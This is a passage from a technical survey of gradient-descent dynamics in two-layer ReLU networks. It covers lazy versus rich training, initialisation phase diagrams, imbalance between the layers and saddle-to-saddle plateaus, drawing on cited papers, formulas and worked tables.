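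The difference comes from the first step, which pushes the positive neuron well past the boundaries of the negative points. The coefficients that this step leaves on those points never change. A step of this size would leave the same coefficients if the inputs were exactly orthogonal. Gradient flow on orthogonal inputs would leave different coefficients, because the neuron's responses to the negative points would stop at zero.

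In simulations, the result depended on the starting weights and the dimension. With 10 points in 2,000 dimensions and two neurons that started active on every point, the activation patterns settled as predicted. When the neurons started from random weights instead, one positively labelled point that began inactive stayed inactive, and the network did not reach zero loss. With the all-active start but only 15 dimensions, the points no longer separated clearly into active and inactive. In another simulation, a single neuron was trained on 10 points in 50 dimensions, starting from random weights with a standard deviation of about 0.0014, and it fit different subsets of the points depending on the random start.

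The proof offers a likely explanation for the instability with two neurons of each sign, mentioned earlier. The lemma guaranteeing that a point stays active for a neuron requires the neuron's response to be at least as large as the network's output at that point, measured in the direction of the label. If two neurons of the same sign share a point equally, each response is half the output, and the lemma no longer applies. Dana and colleagues' argument still guarantees that the larger response stays above zero when the argument's assumptions hold, but the smaller one can fall to zero.

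## Wide networks whose weights barely move

In most of the earlier examples, a few small neurons had to fit the labels, and they turned as they grew. When thousands of neurons fit the labels together, each one need not turn far. In a wide enough network, each neuron typically changes by a small fraction of its starting length, and nearly all the neurons finish training close to their starting directions. This is called the lazy regime, and whether a network trains in it depends on both its width and its initial scale.

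### When the linear approximation lasts

Chizat and colleagues derive a test for lazy training by comparing two changes over one small gradient step. One is the relative fall in the loss. The other is the relative change in the derivative of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, which the linearised model treats as fixed. Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way before the derivative changes much. For the square loss, this is the case when

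Q = ‖h − y‖ · ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here h − y is the difference between the initial outputs and the labels, Dh contains the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and D²h contains the second derivatives, all at the start of training. (They write κ_h for Q.) The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training can be lazy even when Q is large.

In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying all the starting weights by λ multiplies Dh by λ and leaves D²h unchanged. Q therefore shrinks like 1/λ², as long as the initial output does not grow. That output would normally grow like λ², so Chizat and colleagues pair each neuron with another that has the same input weights and the opposite output weight. The two cancel, and the initial output is zero for every λ.

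This is why their experiments reach the lazy regime with large weights. The run with three target neurons, described earlier, used 10 such pairs and 15 data points in the plane. They also trained 50 neurons on 1,000 points in 100 dimensions. The test loss rose with the initial scale and levelled off at the loss of the linearised model.

Width can have the same effect as scale. Suppose the network's output is a sum over m neurons multiplied by a factor s. If the neurons are initialized independently and their expected output is zero, Q is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(sm). With s = 1/√m, both terms vanish as the network widens, so training becomes lazy. With s = 1/m, the second term stays at 1, and the neurons keep moving at any width. In the 100-dimensional experiments, wide networks had a high test error with s = 1/√m and a test error close to zero with s = 1/m.

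### How sharing the work limits each turn

A small example shows how this fits with the earlier result that smaller neurons do not turn more slowly. The only data point is x = (1, 0), with label 1. The network has m balanced neurons that all start at 60° from x with norm λ, and its output is divided by √m. Half of the neurons have a positive output weight and half a negative one, so the initial output is zero.

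To fit the label, the sum of all the neurons' contributions a(w·x) has to rise by √m, an average of 1/√m per neuron. Each contribution starts with size λ²/2. The required change is small relative to this starting size only if √m λ² is much larger than 1.

The same condition follows from comparing how fast the neurons turn with how fast the network fits the label. Dividing the output by √m also divides every neuron's velocity by √m, so a neuron initially turns at sin 60°/√m radians per unit of time, whatever its norm. The network closes the gap to the label at the rate 1.25λ², so fitting takes about 0.8/λ² units of time. Smaller weights therefore leave the initial turning speed unchanged but make fitting slower, which gives the neurons more time to turn.

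For 10,000 neurons, the exact solution gives these values for the neurons with positive output weights:

| λ | √m λ² | Turn by the end of training | Distance moved, relative to starting norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.4° | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 4.3° | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 26° | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 56° | 14 |

The results depend on m and λ only through √m λ², so 100 million neurons with a starting scale of 0.1 give the values in the first row. With a label of 0.01 instead of 1, a network is equally lazy at a hundredth of the √m λ².

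### A map of initialisations

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, sort initialisations by what happens as the width grows. They divide the output by a number α and draw the output weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation β₁ and the input weights from one with standard deviation β₂. If each weight is measured in units of its own starting size, only two combinations of these numbers affect the path of training:

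κ = β₁β₂/α and κ′ = β₁/β₂.

κ sets how much each neuron contributes to the output at the start, and κ′ is the ratio between the two layers' initial weight scales. Two networks with the same width, κ and κ′ follow the same path during training, possibly at different speeds. Practitioners usually tie the scales to the width m, so Luo and colleagues describe each scheme by two exponents, γ and γ′, where κ shrinks roughly like m^(−γ) and κ′ like m^(−γ′).

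They then follow the relative change of the input weights, which is the distance that all the input weights together have moved, divided by their joint starting length. If its largest value during training tends to zero as m grows, the network is in the linear regime. If the value tends to infinity, the network is in the condensed regime. In between is a critical regime where the value stays of order 1. The theorems place the boundary exactly:

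- If γ < 1 or γ′ > γ − 1, the relative change tends to zero.
- If γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1, it tends to infinity.

With equally scaled layers, γ′ = 0 and the boundary is at γ = 1. As in the example, this is because the output can reach a size of about mκ while the weights stay near their starting values, and the labels have size of order 1. The network can therefore fit the labels without its weights moving far only if mκ is not too small. The second condition matters when the output weights start much smaller than the input weights. The output weights can then grow a great deal before the input weights move much, which raises the reachable output to about mκ/κ′.

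The proof for the condensed regime uses the balance law, which in the rescaled units implies that |a| ≤ ‖w‖/κ′ + |a(0)| for every neuron at all times. If the input weights stayed near their starting length, the output would be at most of order mκ + mκ/κ′, which vanishes as m grows. But the output must be at least ¼ to fit a label of ½ or more to the accuracy the theorem assumes training reaches. The input weights therefore have to grow by a factor that increases without limit as m grows. This proves that the weights move far, but not that they align with a few directions, for which the evidence is experimental.

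Several standard schemes can be placed on the phase diagram when the input dimension is fixed and the width grows. Dividing the output by √m and drawing all weights at size 1 gives γ = ½ and γ′ = 0, well inside the linear regime. The He initialisation, designed for ReLUs, has γ = γ′ = ½ and is also in the linear regime. The Xavier initialisation, with γ = 1 and γ′ = 0, lies on the regime's boundary. For any fixed λ, so does Boursier and Flammarion's scheme, which multiplies the weights by λ/√m. Their alignment theorem can therefore hold at infinite width without contradicting the results on lazy training. *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* uses the same two coordinates for smooth activation functions.

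### Four points and 1,000 neurons

Luo and colleagues illustrate the map with 1,000 neurons and four data points on a line. Both layers start at size 1, and the output is divided by m^γ. If we write the same network with the output divided by √m, γ = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1 and γ = 1.75 to λ = 0.013.

For each neuron, they plot the direction of w against the amplitude |a|‖w‖ before and after training. At γ = 0.5, the two plots are nearly identical, and the trained network fits the points with a fairly jagged curve. At γ = 1, the curve is smooth, like a cubic spline. At γ = 1.75, all the large-amplitude neurons point in a few directions, unlike the initial spread, and the curve is close to straight segments joining the points.

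To locate the boundary, they trained networks of 1,000 to 40,000 neurons and measured how the relative change depended on width. The change followed a power law whose exponent was negative in the predicted linear region and positive in the condensed one. The exponent changed sign close to the theoretical boundary. Networks with the same γ and γ′ but different α, β₁ and β₂ had nearly the same exponents. The boundary was in about the same place when the networks learned to output the value of a handwritten digit from MNIST.

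Widening a network does not always make it lazier. In runs with 1,000, 10,000 and a million neurons, the neurons' directions clustered more sharply as width increased when γ was above 1, while on the boundary the clustering hardly changed. The starting scale shrinks with width in these comparisons, and for γ above 1 it shrinks too fast for the extra neurons to compensate.

### How small the weights can be in a lazy network

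The boundary sets a lower limit on the initial scale. If the output is divided by √m and both layers start at scale λ, then κ = λ²/√m. Setting λ = m^(−p) gives γ = ½ + 2p, which is below 1 exactly when p is below ¼. Training is therefore lazy in a wide network when

λ ≫ m^(−1/4).

For m = 10,000 the limit is 0.1, the scale at which the neurons in the one-point example turned by 26°. Training with small weights can still be lazy, but only if their scale is between this limit and 1.

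The theorem of Luo and colleagues gives a more cautious estimate. When γ is below 1, it bounds the relative change by a constant times ln m/(mκ), which here is ln m/(√m λ²). If the constant were 1, the bound for 10,000 neurons would be 0.09 at λ = 1, 1.0 at λ = 0.3 and 9.2 at λ = 0.1. So the bound is of little use at this width unless λ is well above 0.3. The true movement can be much smaller. At λ = 1, the neurons in the one-point example moved by 0.008 of their starting norm.

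The next table shows how the range grows with network width. The last column gives the scale at which the bound falls to 0.1, again assuming a constant of 1.

| Width m | Limit m^(−1/4) | Scale at which the bound is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.1 | 0.96 |
| 10⁸ | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 10¹² | 0.001 | 0.017 |

Read the other way, a network with starting scale λ needs many more than λ⁻⁴ neurons. At λ = 0.001 that is a trillion.

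If the output is not divided at all, lazy training instead requires weights much larger than 1/√m. In the convention of Boursier and Flammarion, this means λ must be much larger than 1, while their alignment theorem requires λ below a small threshold. The lazy-training and alignment results therefore concern different networks, even though both kinds can start with an output close to zero. Min and colleagues trained 50 neurons on digits with undivided output and weights of about 10⁻⁶, far below 1/√m. By this estimate, a network with weights that small would need many more than 10¹² neurons to train lazily.

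The order of the limits in a theorem matters for the same reason. The network always leaves the lazy regime if λ goes to zero at fixed width, but it always enters that regime if the width goes to infinity at fixed λ and the output is divided by √m.

A similar limit applies to deeper networks with smooth activation functions. In *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint*, Li, Luo and Zhou (2024) multiply the standard deviation of each layer's weights by √m and take the product over all layers. Training is lazy if this product grows like a positive power of m. If every layer has the same standard deviation, this condition requires it to be much larger than 1/√m at any depth, as in the two-layer case. However, their bound on how far the weights move grows fourfold with each hidden layer, so deeper networks must be much wider for the guarantee to hold.

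The relative change in these two-layer theorems is an average over the whole weight matrix, so a few neurons can move much more than the average. If the relative change is 0.1, at most 4% of the neurons can have moved by more than half the typical starting norm. In a network of 10,000 neurons, up to 400 could still turn far from their starting directions.

### A few neurons that break away

Experiments with narrower networks show such exceptions. Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *The Quenching-Activation Behavior of the Gradient Descent Dynamics*, start the input weights at a norm of about 1 and the output weights at zero. They compare the network with a random feature model, which keeps the input weights at their random starting values and trains only the output weights. Output weights of size 1/√m would put this network at γ = γ′ = ½ in the phase diagram, in the linear regime. Ma and colleagues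 found that starting the output weights at exactly zero makes little difference.

A network whose output weights start at zero begins like a random feature model, because a neuron does not turn while its output weight is zero. The output weights grow first, and if the width m is large enough, each needs to reach only about 1/m to fit the data. With n data points, the network and the random feature model stay close throughout training if the width is at least of order n² times a factor that depends on the data. They also stayed close in one run with 2,000 neurons and 200 data points.

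In a smaller run, Ma and colleagues trained 200 neurons to imitate a single target neuron in 100 dimensions, using the exact average loss over all inputs, which is equivalent to having infinitely many data points. The loss followed that of the random feature model until the random feature model stopped improving. After that, two neurons acquired large output weights and turned towards the target, while the output weights of all the others decayed towards zero. Ma and colleagues call these other neurons "quenched". The quenched neurons changed direction very slowly because their output weights were so small.

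When the target was an average of neurons spread around a circle, the loss stayed nearly constant for long periods and dropped each time a few more neurons left the quenched group. The neurons that left were roughly those with the largest output weights in the random feature solution.

A network in the linear region of the map can behave like this because the data are infinite. The theorems on lazy training fix the data set and let the width grow, so a given width may be enough for a few points and far too small for many. Ma and colleagues varied the width for 200 points in 19 dimensions. With 30 neurons, a few neurons became dominant, and the test error kept falling after the network left the path of the random feature model. With 150 neurons, the test error levelled off soon after the network left that path, and no small group of neurons clearly became dominant.

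The split into a few moving neurons and many nearly fixed ones did not appear when the target needed a very large set of neurons, each with a small contribution. It also did not appear when the output was divided by m, because almost all the neurons moved and contributed in that case.

### A race between fitting and turning

In the one-point example, the network takes a time of order 1/λ² to fit its label, and the neurons take a time of order √m to turn. Training is lazy if the network fits the label before the neurons turn. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, measured the same two times in networks with three hidden layers and Softplus units, which are smoothed ReLUs. Most of their runs used 10,000 pictures of clothes sorted into two classes.

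They kept the starting weights fixed, subtracted the initial output from the network's output and multiplied the difference by a factor c (α in their notation). They also divided the loss by c², so that a lazy network takes about the same time to fit the data at any width m and any c. The dynamics stay linear until a time of order √m c. If this is much longer than the fitting time, training finishes before the weights have changed appreciably. Otherwise the output is still too small at that time, and the rest of its growth is nonlinear.

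The crossover is therefore at c of order 1/√m. The tangent kernel is the table of inner products between the output's gradients at pairs of inputs, and it stays constant if training is exactly linear. Geiger and colleagues plotted the rescaled test error and the kernel's relative change against √m c, and for each quantity the results from networks of different widths fell on a single curve. The kernel's relative change was of order 1 at the crossover and shrank like 1/(√m c) on the lazy side.

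In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying the output by c is the same as multiplying both layers' weights by √c. The crossover at c ~ 1/√m therefore corresponds to a weight scale of λ ~ m^(−1/4), which agrees with the phase diagram.

Whether lazy training gives better predictions depends on the task. Chizat and colleagues found that it made image classifiers much less accurate. A widened VGG-11 network reached 89.7% test accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs with standard training and 61.7% when trained as a linearised model. In experiments by Geiger and colleagues, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 also did worse with lazy training, but fully connected networks usually did better with it.

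### How many neurons switch

The criterion of Chizat and colleagues assumes a smooth model. A ReLU network has kinks, so a proof that it trains lazily must also limit how many neurons switch on or off at the data points. Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, counted these switches in a simple case. They froze all the weights of a two-layer network at random values of order 1, divided the output by √m and trained only the biases. If the bias is treated as one more entry of w, each neuron can move only along that axis.

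As long as no neuron switches, this training is exactly linear least squares. Over a fixed training time, each bias moves by at most order 1/√m. A neuron can therefore switch at a data point only if its input there, w·x plus the bias, starts within about that distance of zero. Only a share of order 1/√m of the neurons start that close. The number that switch at each point can grow like √m, but their share of the network shrinks as m grows.

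Chaudhari and Moura trained networks on 30 points from the unit sphere in five dimensions. The table gives the average number of neurons per data point that were in a different state after training.

| Width | Neurons switched per point | Share of the network | Difference from the fixed-pattern model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 17% |
| 1,024 | 57 | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| 4,096 | 117 | 2.9% | 2.1% |
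| 16,384 | 231 | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The last column gives the difference between the network's test predictions and those of a linear model that keeps every activation pattern as it was at the start. The difference is measured relative to how far the linear model's predictions moved during training.

These counts are for one data point at a time, but a neuron leaves its activation cone if it switches at any data point. In the widest network, the 30 points together account for about 6,900 switches among 16,384 neurons, so between 1.4% and 42% of the neurons ended outside their starting cones, depending on how the switches overlap. At the same rate, about 70 data points would produce an average of one switch per neuron. A lazy network can therefore follow its linear approximation closely even though many of its neurons have changed cones, because each of those neurons started near a boundary and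 moved only a short distance to cross it.

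## Networks whose two layers start at different scales

A neuron can also keep its direction because its output weight is too small to move its input weights. A network with ordinary random input weights and output weights near zero therefore changes only its output weights at first. Whether its neurons keep their directions after that depends on how large the output weights must become to fit the data.

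### The imbalance of a neuron

Write δ = a² − ‖w‖² for a neuron's imbalance, which gradient flow keeps constant, and q = a‖w‖ for its contribution. These two numbers fix the size of both layers' weights:

a² = ½(√(δ² + 4q²) + δ) and ‖w‖² = ½(√(δ² + 4q²) − δ).

The equations of motion give the rate at which the contribution changes:

dq/dt = √(δ² + 4q²) · (u·D).

This rate depends only on the size of δ, but the turning speed, which is proportional to |a|/‖w‖, also depends on the sign of δ. The three neurons below each have a contribution of 0.01, so they compute the same function if they share a direction.

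| a | ‖w‖ | δ | Turning speed, in units of ‖D‖ sin θ | Growth of q, in units of ‖D‖ cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | about 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 1 | about −1 | 0.01 | 1 |

The neuron with the shortest input weight vector turns fastest. Kunin and colleagues call a start "upstream" when δ is positive, because the earlier layer then learns faster, and "downstream" when δ is negative. If the layers have separate learning rates η_a and η_w, the conserved quantity is η_w a² − η_a‖w‖², so raising the input layer's learning rate acts like enlarging the output weights.

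The imbalance matters only while |δ| is large compared with q. Suppose a neuron starts with ‖w‖ = 0.001 and a = 0, so that δ is −0.000001. By the time its contribution q reaches 0.00001, the ratio |a|/‖w‖ is 0.95 and the neuron turns almost like a balanced one. Multiplying all the initial weights by λ multiplies δ by λ², so when the initial weights are very small, the effect of an unequal start fades early in training.

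### One linear neuron, solved exactly

Kunin and colleagues solve for the whole course of training of a single neuron without the ReLU, f(x) = a(w·x). They assume whitened inputs, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The product aw then has a single best value, which they call β*. Their solution describes how the contribution q and the cosine φ between w and β* change during training.

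If δ is large and positive, w points along β* (or opposite to it) before q has changed much, and q then approaches its final value exponentially. If δ is zero and the start is tiny, the neuron aligns while it is small and grows afterwards, as in the earlier examples. If δ is large and negative, q quickly reaches φ‖β*‖, the best value for the neuron's current direction. Only then does the neuron turn noticeably, at the rate

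dφ/dt = (‖β*‖²/|δ|) · φ(1 − φ²).

By this formula, a neuron that starts 60° from β* needs about 2.5|δ|/‖β*‖² units of time to come within 8° of it. For δ = −100 and ‖β*‖ = 1, that is 250 units, while q settles in a time of order 0.01. Kunin and colleagues call this slow stage a delayed rich phase. Training is usually called rich, as opposed to lazy, when the tangent kernel changes substantially.

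The neuron turns in the slow stage because its starting direction cannot fit the data. If instead many vectors fit the data exactly, Kunin and colleagues prove that the trained product minimizes a sum of two terms, one that penalizes its length and one that favors alignment with the starting direction. For a tiny starting product and a very negative δ, this sum reduces to ‖β‖ − u₀·β, where u₀ is the starting direction. It is zero for any β along u₀, so the neuron keeps its starting direction permanently if a vector in that direction fits the data. If δ is zero or positive and the starting product is tiny, the neuron finds the shortest solution.

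### Linear networks that are lazy from a near-zero output

*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) extends the exact solution to linear networks with many neurons and several outputs. The solution assumes whitened inputs, a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, and the same imbalance throughout the hidden layer, W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = δI, where W₁ and W₂ are the two weight matrices and I is the identity matrix. (The paper's symbol for δ is λ.)

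The task consists of several input-output patterns, each with a strength s. If the starting weights already line up with these patterns, the network at δ = 0 learns each pattern along an S-shaped curve, the strongest first. As |δ| grows, every curve approaches 1 − exp(−|δ|t), so the network learns all patterns at the same speed, as in lazy training. This happens even if the network's output starts near zero.

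"Small scale" here refers to the product of the two layers. The solution depends on √(s² + δ²/4), where s is the strength of a pattern and δ is the imbalance between the layers, so the imbalance dominates only if |δ| is well above 2s. This requires one of the layers to have large weights. If every weight starts near 0.001 in a network of moderate size, δ is far too small to make training lazy for patterns of strength 1.

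Some weights can change direction even in lazy training. Dominé and colleagues find that the layer with larger weights stays close to a task-independent matrix while the layer with smaller weights aligns with the task. The smaller layer contributes so little to the tangent kernel that the kernel stays constant. They call this a semi-structured lazy regime.

The effect of δ also depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs. A network with more inputs than outputs is lazy for large positive δ, but for large negative δ it is lazy only at first and then enters the delayed rich phase. With more outputs than inputs, the signs are reversed. With equal numbers, the network is lazy in both limits. The delayed rich phase occurs because no exact fit is close enough to the starting weights, so the network must eventually change their directions.

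### What the ReLU changes

In a linear network, a large positive δ lets the input weights turn quickly without affecting the kernel. In a ReLU network, the same fast turning changes which data points activate each neuron, and this changes the kernel. This is why Kunin and colleagues find that larger output weights make a ReLU network learn features quickly but make a linear network lazy.

To test this, they trained a wide ReLU network on data generated by a narrow one. The input weights started with norm τ/α and the output weights at ±ατ. Each neuron's contribution therefore had size τ² for every α, while the imbalance δ was τ²(α² − 1/α²). With two-dimensional inputs and small τ, the neurons lined up with those of the narrow network when δ was positive and showed no alignment when δ was negative.

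With 100-dimensional inputs, the test loss was lowest for small τ and large positive δ. The activation patterns changed a great deal in those runs, but the weights moved only a short distance. With small τ and negative δ, the weights had to travel far to fit the data. (One of the paper's captions labels the corner with small τ and positive δ as lazy, but the text and the measured activation changes describe fast feature learning.)

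Kunin and colleagues also changed the balance in practical models by dividing the first layer's starting weights by a factor. In models without normalization layers, they multiplied the last layer by the same factor, which kept the initial output unchanged. Larger factors made the first filters of an image classifier look more like edge detectors and reduced the data needed to learn an artificial hierarchical task. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, smaller starting embeddings shortened the time to "grokking", the late jump from memorizing examples to generalizing. The embeddings made up less than 6% of the parameters. These results fit the theory, but no exact solution exists for these deeper models.

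### How wide the network must be

Small output weights hold the neurons in place only if the network can fit the data before those weights catch up with the input weights. Suppose a neuron starts with a = 0 and its driving vector D keeps its direction. The part of w perpendicular to D is constant and ‖w‖² = ‖w(0)‖² + a², so

sin θ = sin θ(0) · ‖w(0)‖ / √(‖w(0)‖² + a²).

A neuron that starts at 60° from D has turned by half a degree when a reaches a tenth of ‖w(0)‖, and by 22° when a equals ‖w(0)‖.

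In the earlier example with one data point of label 1, let m neurons start at 60° from the point, with output weights of zero and an undivided output. Each output weight has to reach about 2/(m‖w(0)‖), which is small relative to ‖w(0)‖ only if m‖w(0)‖² is large. This product equals the √m λ² of the earlier table, so the two kinds of start can be compared directly:

| m‖w(0)‖² | Turn when the layers start equal | Turn when the output weights start at zero |
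|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4° | 0.02° |
| 9 | 4.3° | 2.0° |
| 1 | 26° | 21° |
| 0.01 | 56° | 55° |

Starting the output weights at zero reduces how far the neurons turn by a factor of twenty in the first row and has almost no effect in the last. In this example, neurons with input weights of norm 0.001 would stay near their starting directions only if the network had many more than a million neurons.

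E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties*, prove a general version for inputs and input weight vectors of length 1, output weights of ±β, and labels at most 1 in size. They bound how far each neuron's input weight vector can move, whereas the phase-diagram theorem averages over the weight matrix. For any fixed β, the bound shrinks to zero as the network widens. With β = 0, it falls like 1/m², in line with the last column of the table.

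The required width is large. For n data points and a failure probability p, it is of order

n² ln(n²/p) / (p μ⁴),

where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares the neurons' average responses to each pair of points. E and colleagues note that μ is at most 1/n, so the width must grow at least like n⁶. For 50 points, n⁶ is about 16 billion.

At such widths, the gap between the network's function and that of the random feature model is at most of order

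(1/μ) · (1/√m + β + √m β³),

which vanishes as m grows if β shrinks faster than m^(−1/6). For 10,000 neurons, m^(−1/6) is about 0.2, and the common choice β = 1/√m is 0.01. With larger β, each neuron still barely moves in a wide enough network. However, the input weights then have a non-negligible share in the kernel, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the network follows the random feature model.

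In experiments, the match appeared at much smaller widths. E and colleagues trained networks on 50 points in 10 dimensions, with labels from one target neuron and β = 0. With 1,000 neurons, the network and the random feature model had almost the same loss curves. With 50 neurons, both fitted the data, but the network was faster. With four, only the network fitted the data, and its test error was lower than the 50-neuron network's.

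E and colleagues show that if β is of order 1/m, an input weight vector moves by at most O(t² + t/m) up to time t, within any fixed training period. The output weights grow in proportion to t and drive the movement of the input weights. A network of any width therefore resembles a random feature model early in training.

A network stops resembling a random feature model when some output weights become large. Ma and colleagues observed this in a network of 100 neurons, where the output weights at first changed much faster than the input weights. Some of the large output weights later shrank.

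### The same starting function with different outcomes

A neuron with small output weights can also keep its starting direction because another neuron fits the data first. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, isolates this effect. ("Gauge" means the freedom to enlarge a neuron's output weight and shrink its input weights without changing its function.) Eight neurons learn a single target neuron from Gaussian inputs. They all start in the same direction, and each contributes 1/8.

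A neuron with imbalance δ = +32 has an output weight of about 5.7 and an input norm of about 0.02, and δ = −32 swaps these values. If all eight neurons have δ = +32, they turn together and share the target equally. If one has δ = +32 and the other seven have −32, that one neuron learns the target and the contributions of the others shrink to zero. The network's initial and final functions are the same in both cases.

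Wang proves that a single neuron takes time of order 1/|δ| to align with the target when δ is large and positive, and of order |δ| when δ is large and negative. (Wang writes D for |δ|.) A group of m identical neurons with the same δ behaves as one neuron with imbalance mδ. If their output weights are small, they therefore keep their direction for a time proportional to m|δ|, which is close to the m‖w(0)‖² of the table, and then turn to the target.

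With mixed imbalances, the seven neurons never make that turn. The neuron with positive δ comes close to the target within a time of order 1/|δ|, after which the loss falls exponentially at a rate proportional to |δ|. This is too fast for the seven to turn by more than about 1/δ² in total, so they stay close to their starting directions. Their output weights shrink to zero, but their input weights are far from small, with norms approaching √|δ|, or 5.7 in the example.

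The theorem requires all the neurons to start within 60° of the target, and |δ| must exceed a threshold that grows with m. The neurons' starting directions can differ slightly, but the allowed difference shrinks as the network widens. The result also depends on training without weight decay. Wang shows that weight decay of strength c shrinks the imbalance like exp(−2ct), which would gradually remove the difference between the layers.

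The starting direction still matters when there are several target neurons to learn. In Wang's experiments with two target neurons in 10 dimensions, eight neurons started in different directions, and two of them had positive δ. When these two started near different targets, they learned both targets in all 20 random starts. Giving positive δ to another such pair changed which neurons learned the targets. When both neurons with positive δ started nearer the first target, other neurons sometimes kept part of the second.

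### Two small layers of similar size

When both layers start small and at similar sizes, the imbalance between them does not keep neurons from changing direction. *When Both Layers Learn* (Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi, 2026) studies this case for a linear target y = v·x with Gaussian inputs. Two ReLU neurons can represent this target exactly, one pointing along v with a positive output weight and the other along −v with a negative one. Both layers of each neuron start with norms of about λ (σ in the paper), and the output weights start with the correct signs.

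Gradient descent provably reaches this solution with high probability if the number of data points is at least a constant times the dimension. The input weights first come within 9° of their targets, in a number of steps that does not depend on λ. The norms then grow for a number of steps proportional to ln(1/λ), and finally the error shrinks geometrically. Each finite step changes the imbalance slightly, by at most a multiple of the squared distance to the solution, so the total drift stays bounded.

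The theorem describes λ as "moderately small", but for a target vector of length 1, the constants in the proof allow a λ of roughly 10⁻³⁵⁷. The same phases appeared in a run with λ = 10⁻⁴.

In the experiments, the signs of the output weights mattered more than the exact scale. With two neurons and random signs, training failed only when both output weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time. The loss has flat stationary points where both neurons lie along one line through the target direction and fit only half of the inputs.

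Tinaz and colleagues found that in a network with four neurons, no single neuron pointed along v or −v at the end of training. The input weights of the neurons with positive output weights added up to v, and the input weights of those with negative output weights added up to −v. Two opposite neurons with opposite output signs make a linear function, so two such pairs can fit the target as long as their directions add up correctly. The data therefore do not determine each neuron's direction.

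## What happens when the neurons grow

A neuron follows the equations of the early phase only while the network's output is much smaller than the labels. Once the output reaches a noticeable fraction of them, the errors e_k shrink and the driving vector D changes. For the square loss and a neuron that stays in its cone,

D(t) = D(0) − (1/n) Σ f(x_k) x_k, summed over the neuron's active points,

where D(0) is the value at zero output. Every neuron contributes to f, so each one now influences all the others that are active on the same data points.

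### Two neurons that share one data point

Take a single data point x = (1, 0) with label 1, and two balanced neurons with positive output weights and norm 0.001. One starts at 35° from x and the other at 80°. Both have the driving vector D = (1 − f(x))x, which gets shorter as the output grows but keeps its direction. The exact solution for a constant D therefore still holds if s stands for the integral of ‖D‖ over time. Both neurons turn towards x, and once they have nearly aligned with it, the output follows

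df/dt = 2f(1 − f).

The output reaches 1% of the label at about t = 4.5 and 99% at about t = 9.1. If the starting norm is 0.000001 instead, these times become 11.4 and 16.0. The rise takes 4.6 units of time in both cases, so a smaller initial scale lengthens the flat part of the loss curve but not the drop.

At the end of training, both neurons lie within about 0.1° of x. The one that started at 35° supplies 71% of the output and the other 29%. Either neuron could have fitted the label alone, but they stop growing when their combined output reaches it, because D is then zero.

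### How large a head start can become

While D is constant, the contribution a‖w‖ of a balanced neuron with positive output weight grows at the proportional rate 2‖D‖ cos θ. In the example, this rate is 1.64 for the neuron at 35° and 0.35 for the one at 80°. If the angles stayed fixed, the first neuron's contribution would be more than 600 times the second's after 5 units of time.

The angles change as the neurons grow. The neuron that starts at 80° turns towards D, and its growth rate catches up with the other neuron's. The ratio is 2.06 at t = 1 and, at any initial scale, never exceeds 2.40, the late-time value given earlier for these two angles.

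One neuron can keep an exponential lead over another only if their growth rates differ after alignment, which means their driving vectors have different lengths. In the earlier example with four orthogonal points, neuron A's driving vector has length 0.433 and neuron B's has length 0.354. When A reaches norm 1, B has norm about λ^0.18. A's contribution is about 160 times B's at λ = 10⁻⁶, and about 25,000 times B's at λ = 10⁻¹². The starting directions also decide this lead, because they determine which points each neuron is active on.

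### From one plateau to the next

With several data points, the neurons that grow first often fit only some of the labels. The loss then levels off near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some small changes to the weights would still lower the loss. The other neurons are still tiny, so they follow the early-phase equations again, with a new D that depends on the remaining errors. Researchers call this sequence of plateaus and sudden drops in the loss saddle-to-saddle dynamics, or incremental learning.

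*Alternating Gradient Flows* turns this into a procedure for predicting training. It separates dormant neurons, whose output is negligible, from active ones. During a plateau each dormant neuron moves independently, and the next to become active is the first to reach a norm of about 1. For a balanced neuron with a positive output weight, this happens when

∫ u·D dt = ln(1/‖w(0)‖).

The waiting time therefore depends on the neuron's starting norm and on its alignment throughout the plateau. The active neurons then lower the loss until they reach a minimum, and the remaining errors drive the next round. An active neuron can also shrink and become dormant again. The paper proves that gradient flow matches the procedure in the limit of vanishing weights for diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights. It leaves the general case open.

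In 2025 *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* listed a proof covering the whole course of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks. Town and colleagues have since given such a proof for two-layer ReLU networks on orthogonal data. Their proof has to track the growth that neurons carry over from one plateau to the next. If a neuron's norm is λ^c, c starts at 1 and falls at the rate ‖D‖ when time is measured in units of ln(1/λ). In the four-point example, neuron B has reached c = 0.18 by the time neuron A has fit its points. B then needs only another 0.73 ln(1/λ) to become large, although its driving vector has shrunk to length 0.25. Starting from c = 1, it would need 4 ln(1/λ).

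In *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2025) prove a weaker statement for general data. In a network with one output and the square loss, any path that lowers the loss from a saddle must change a neuron whose output weight is zero. If training started from vanishing weights, the balance law implies that this neuron's input weights are zero too. Each escape from a saddle therefore requires some tiny neurons to grow, and large neurons that point the same way cannot start the escape by moving apart. This is easiest to see inside one activation cone, where the joint output of a group of neurons depends only on the sum of their a_j w_j, so the neurons can separate without changing the function.

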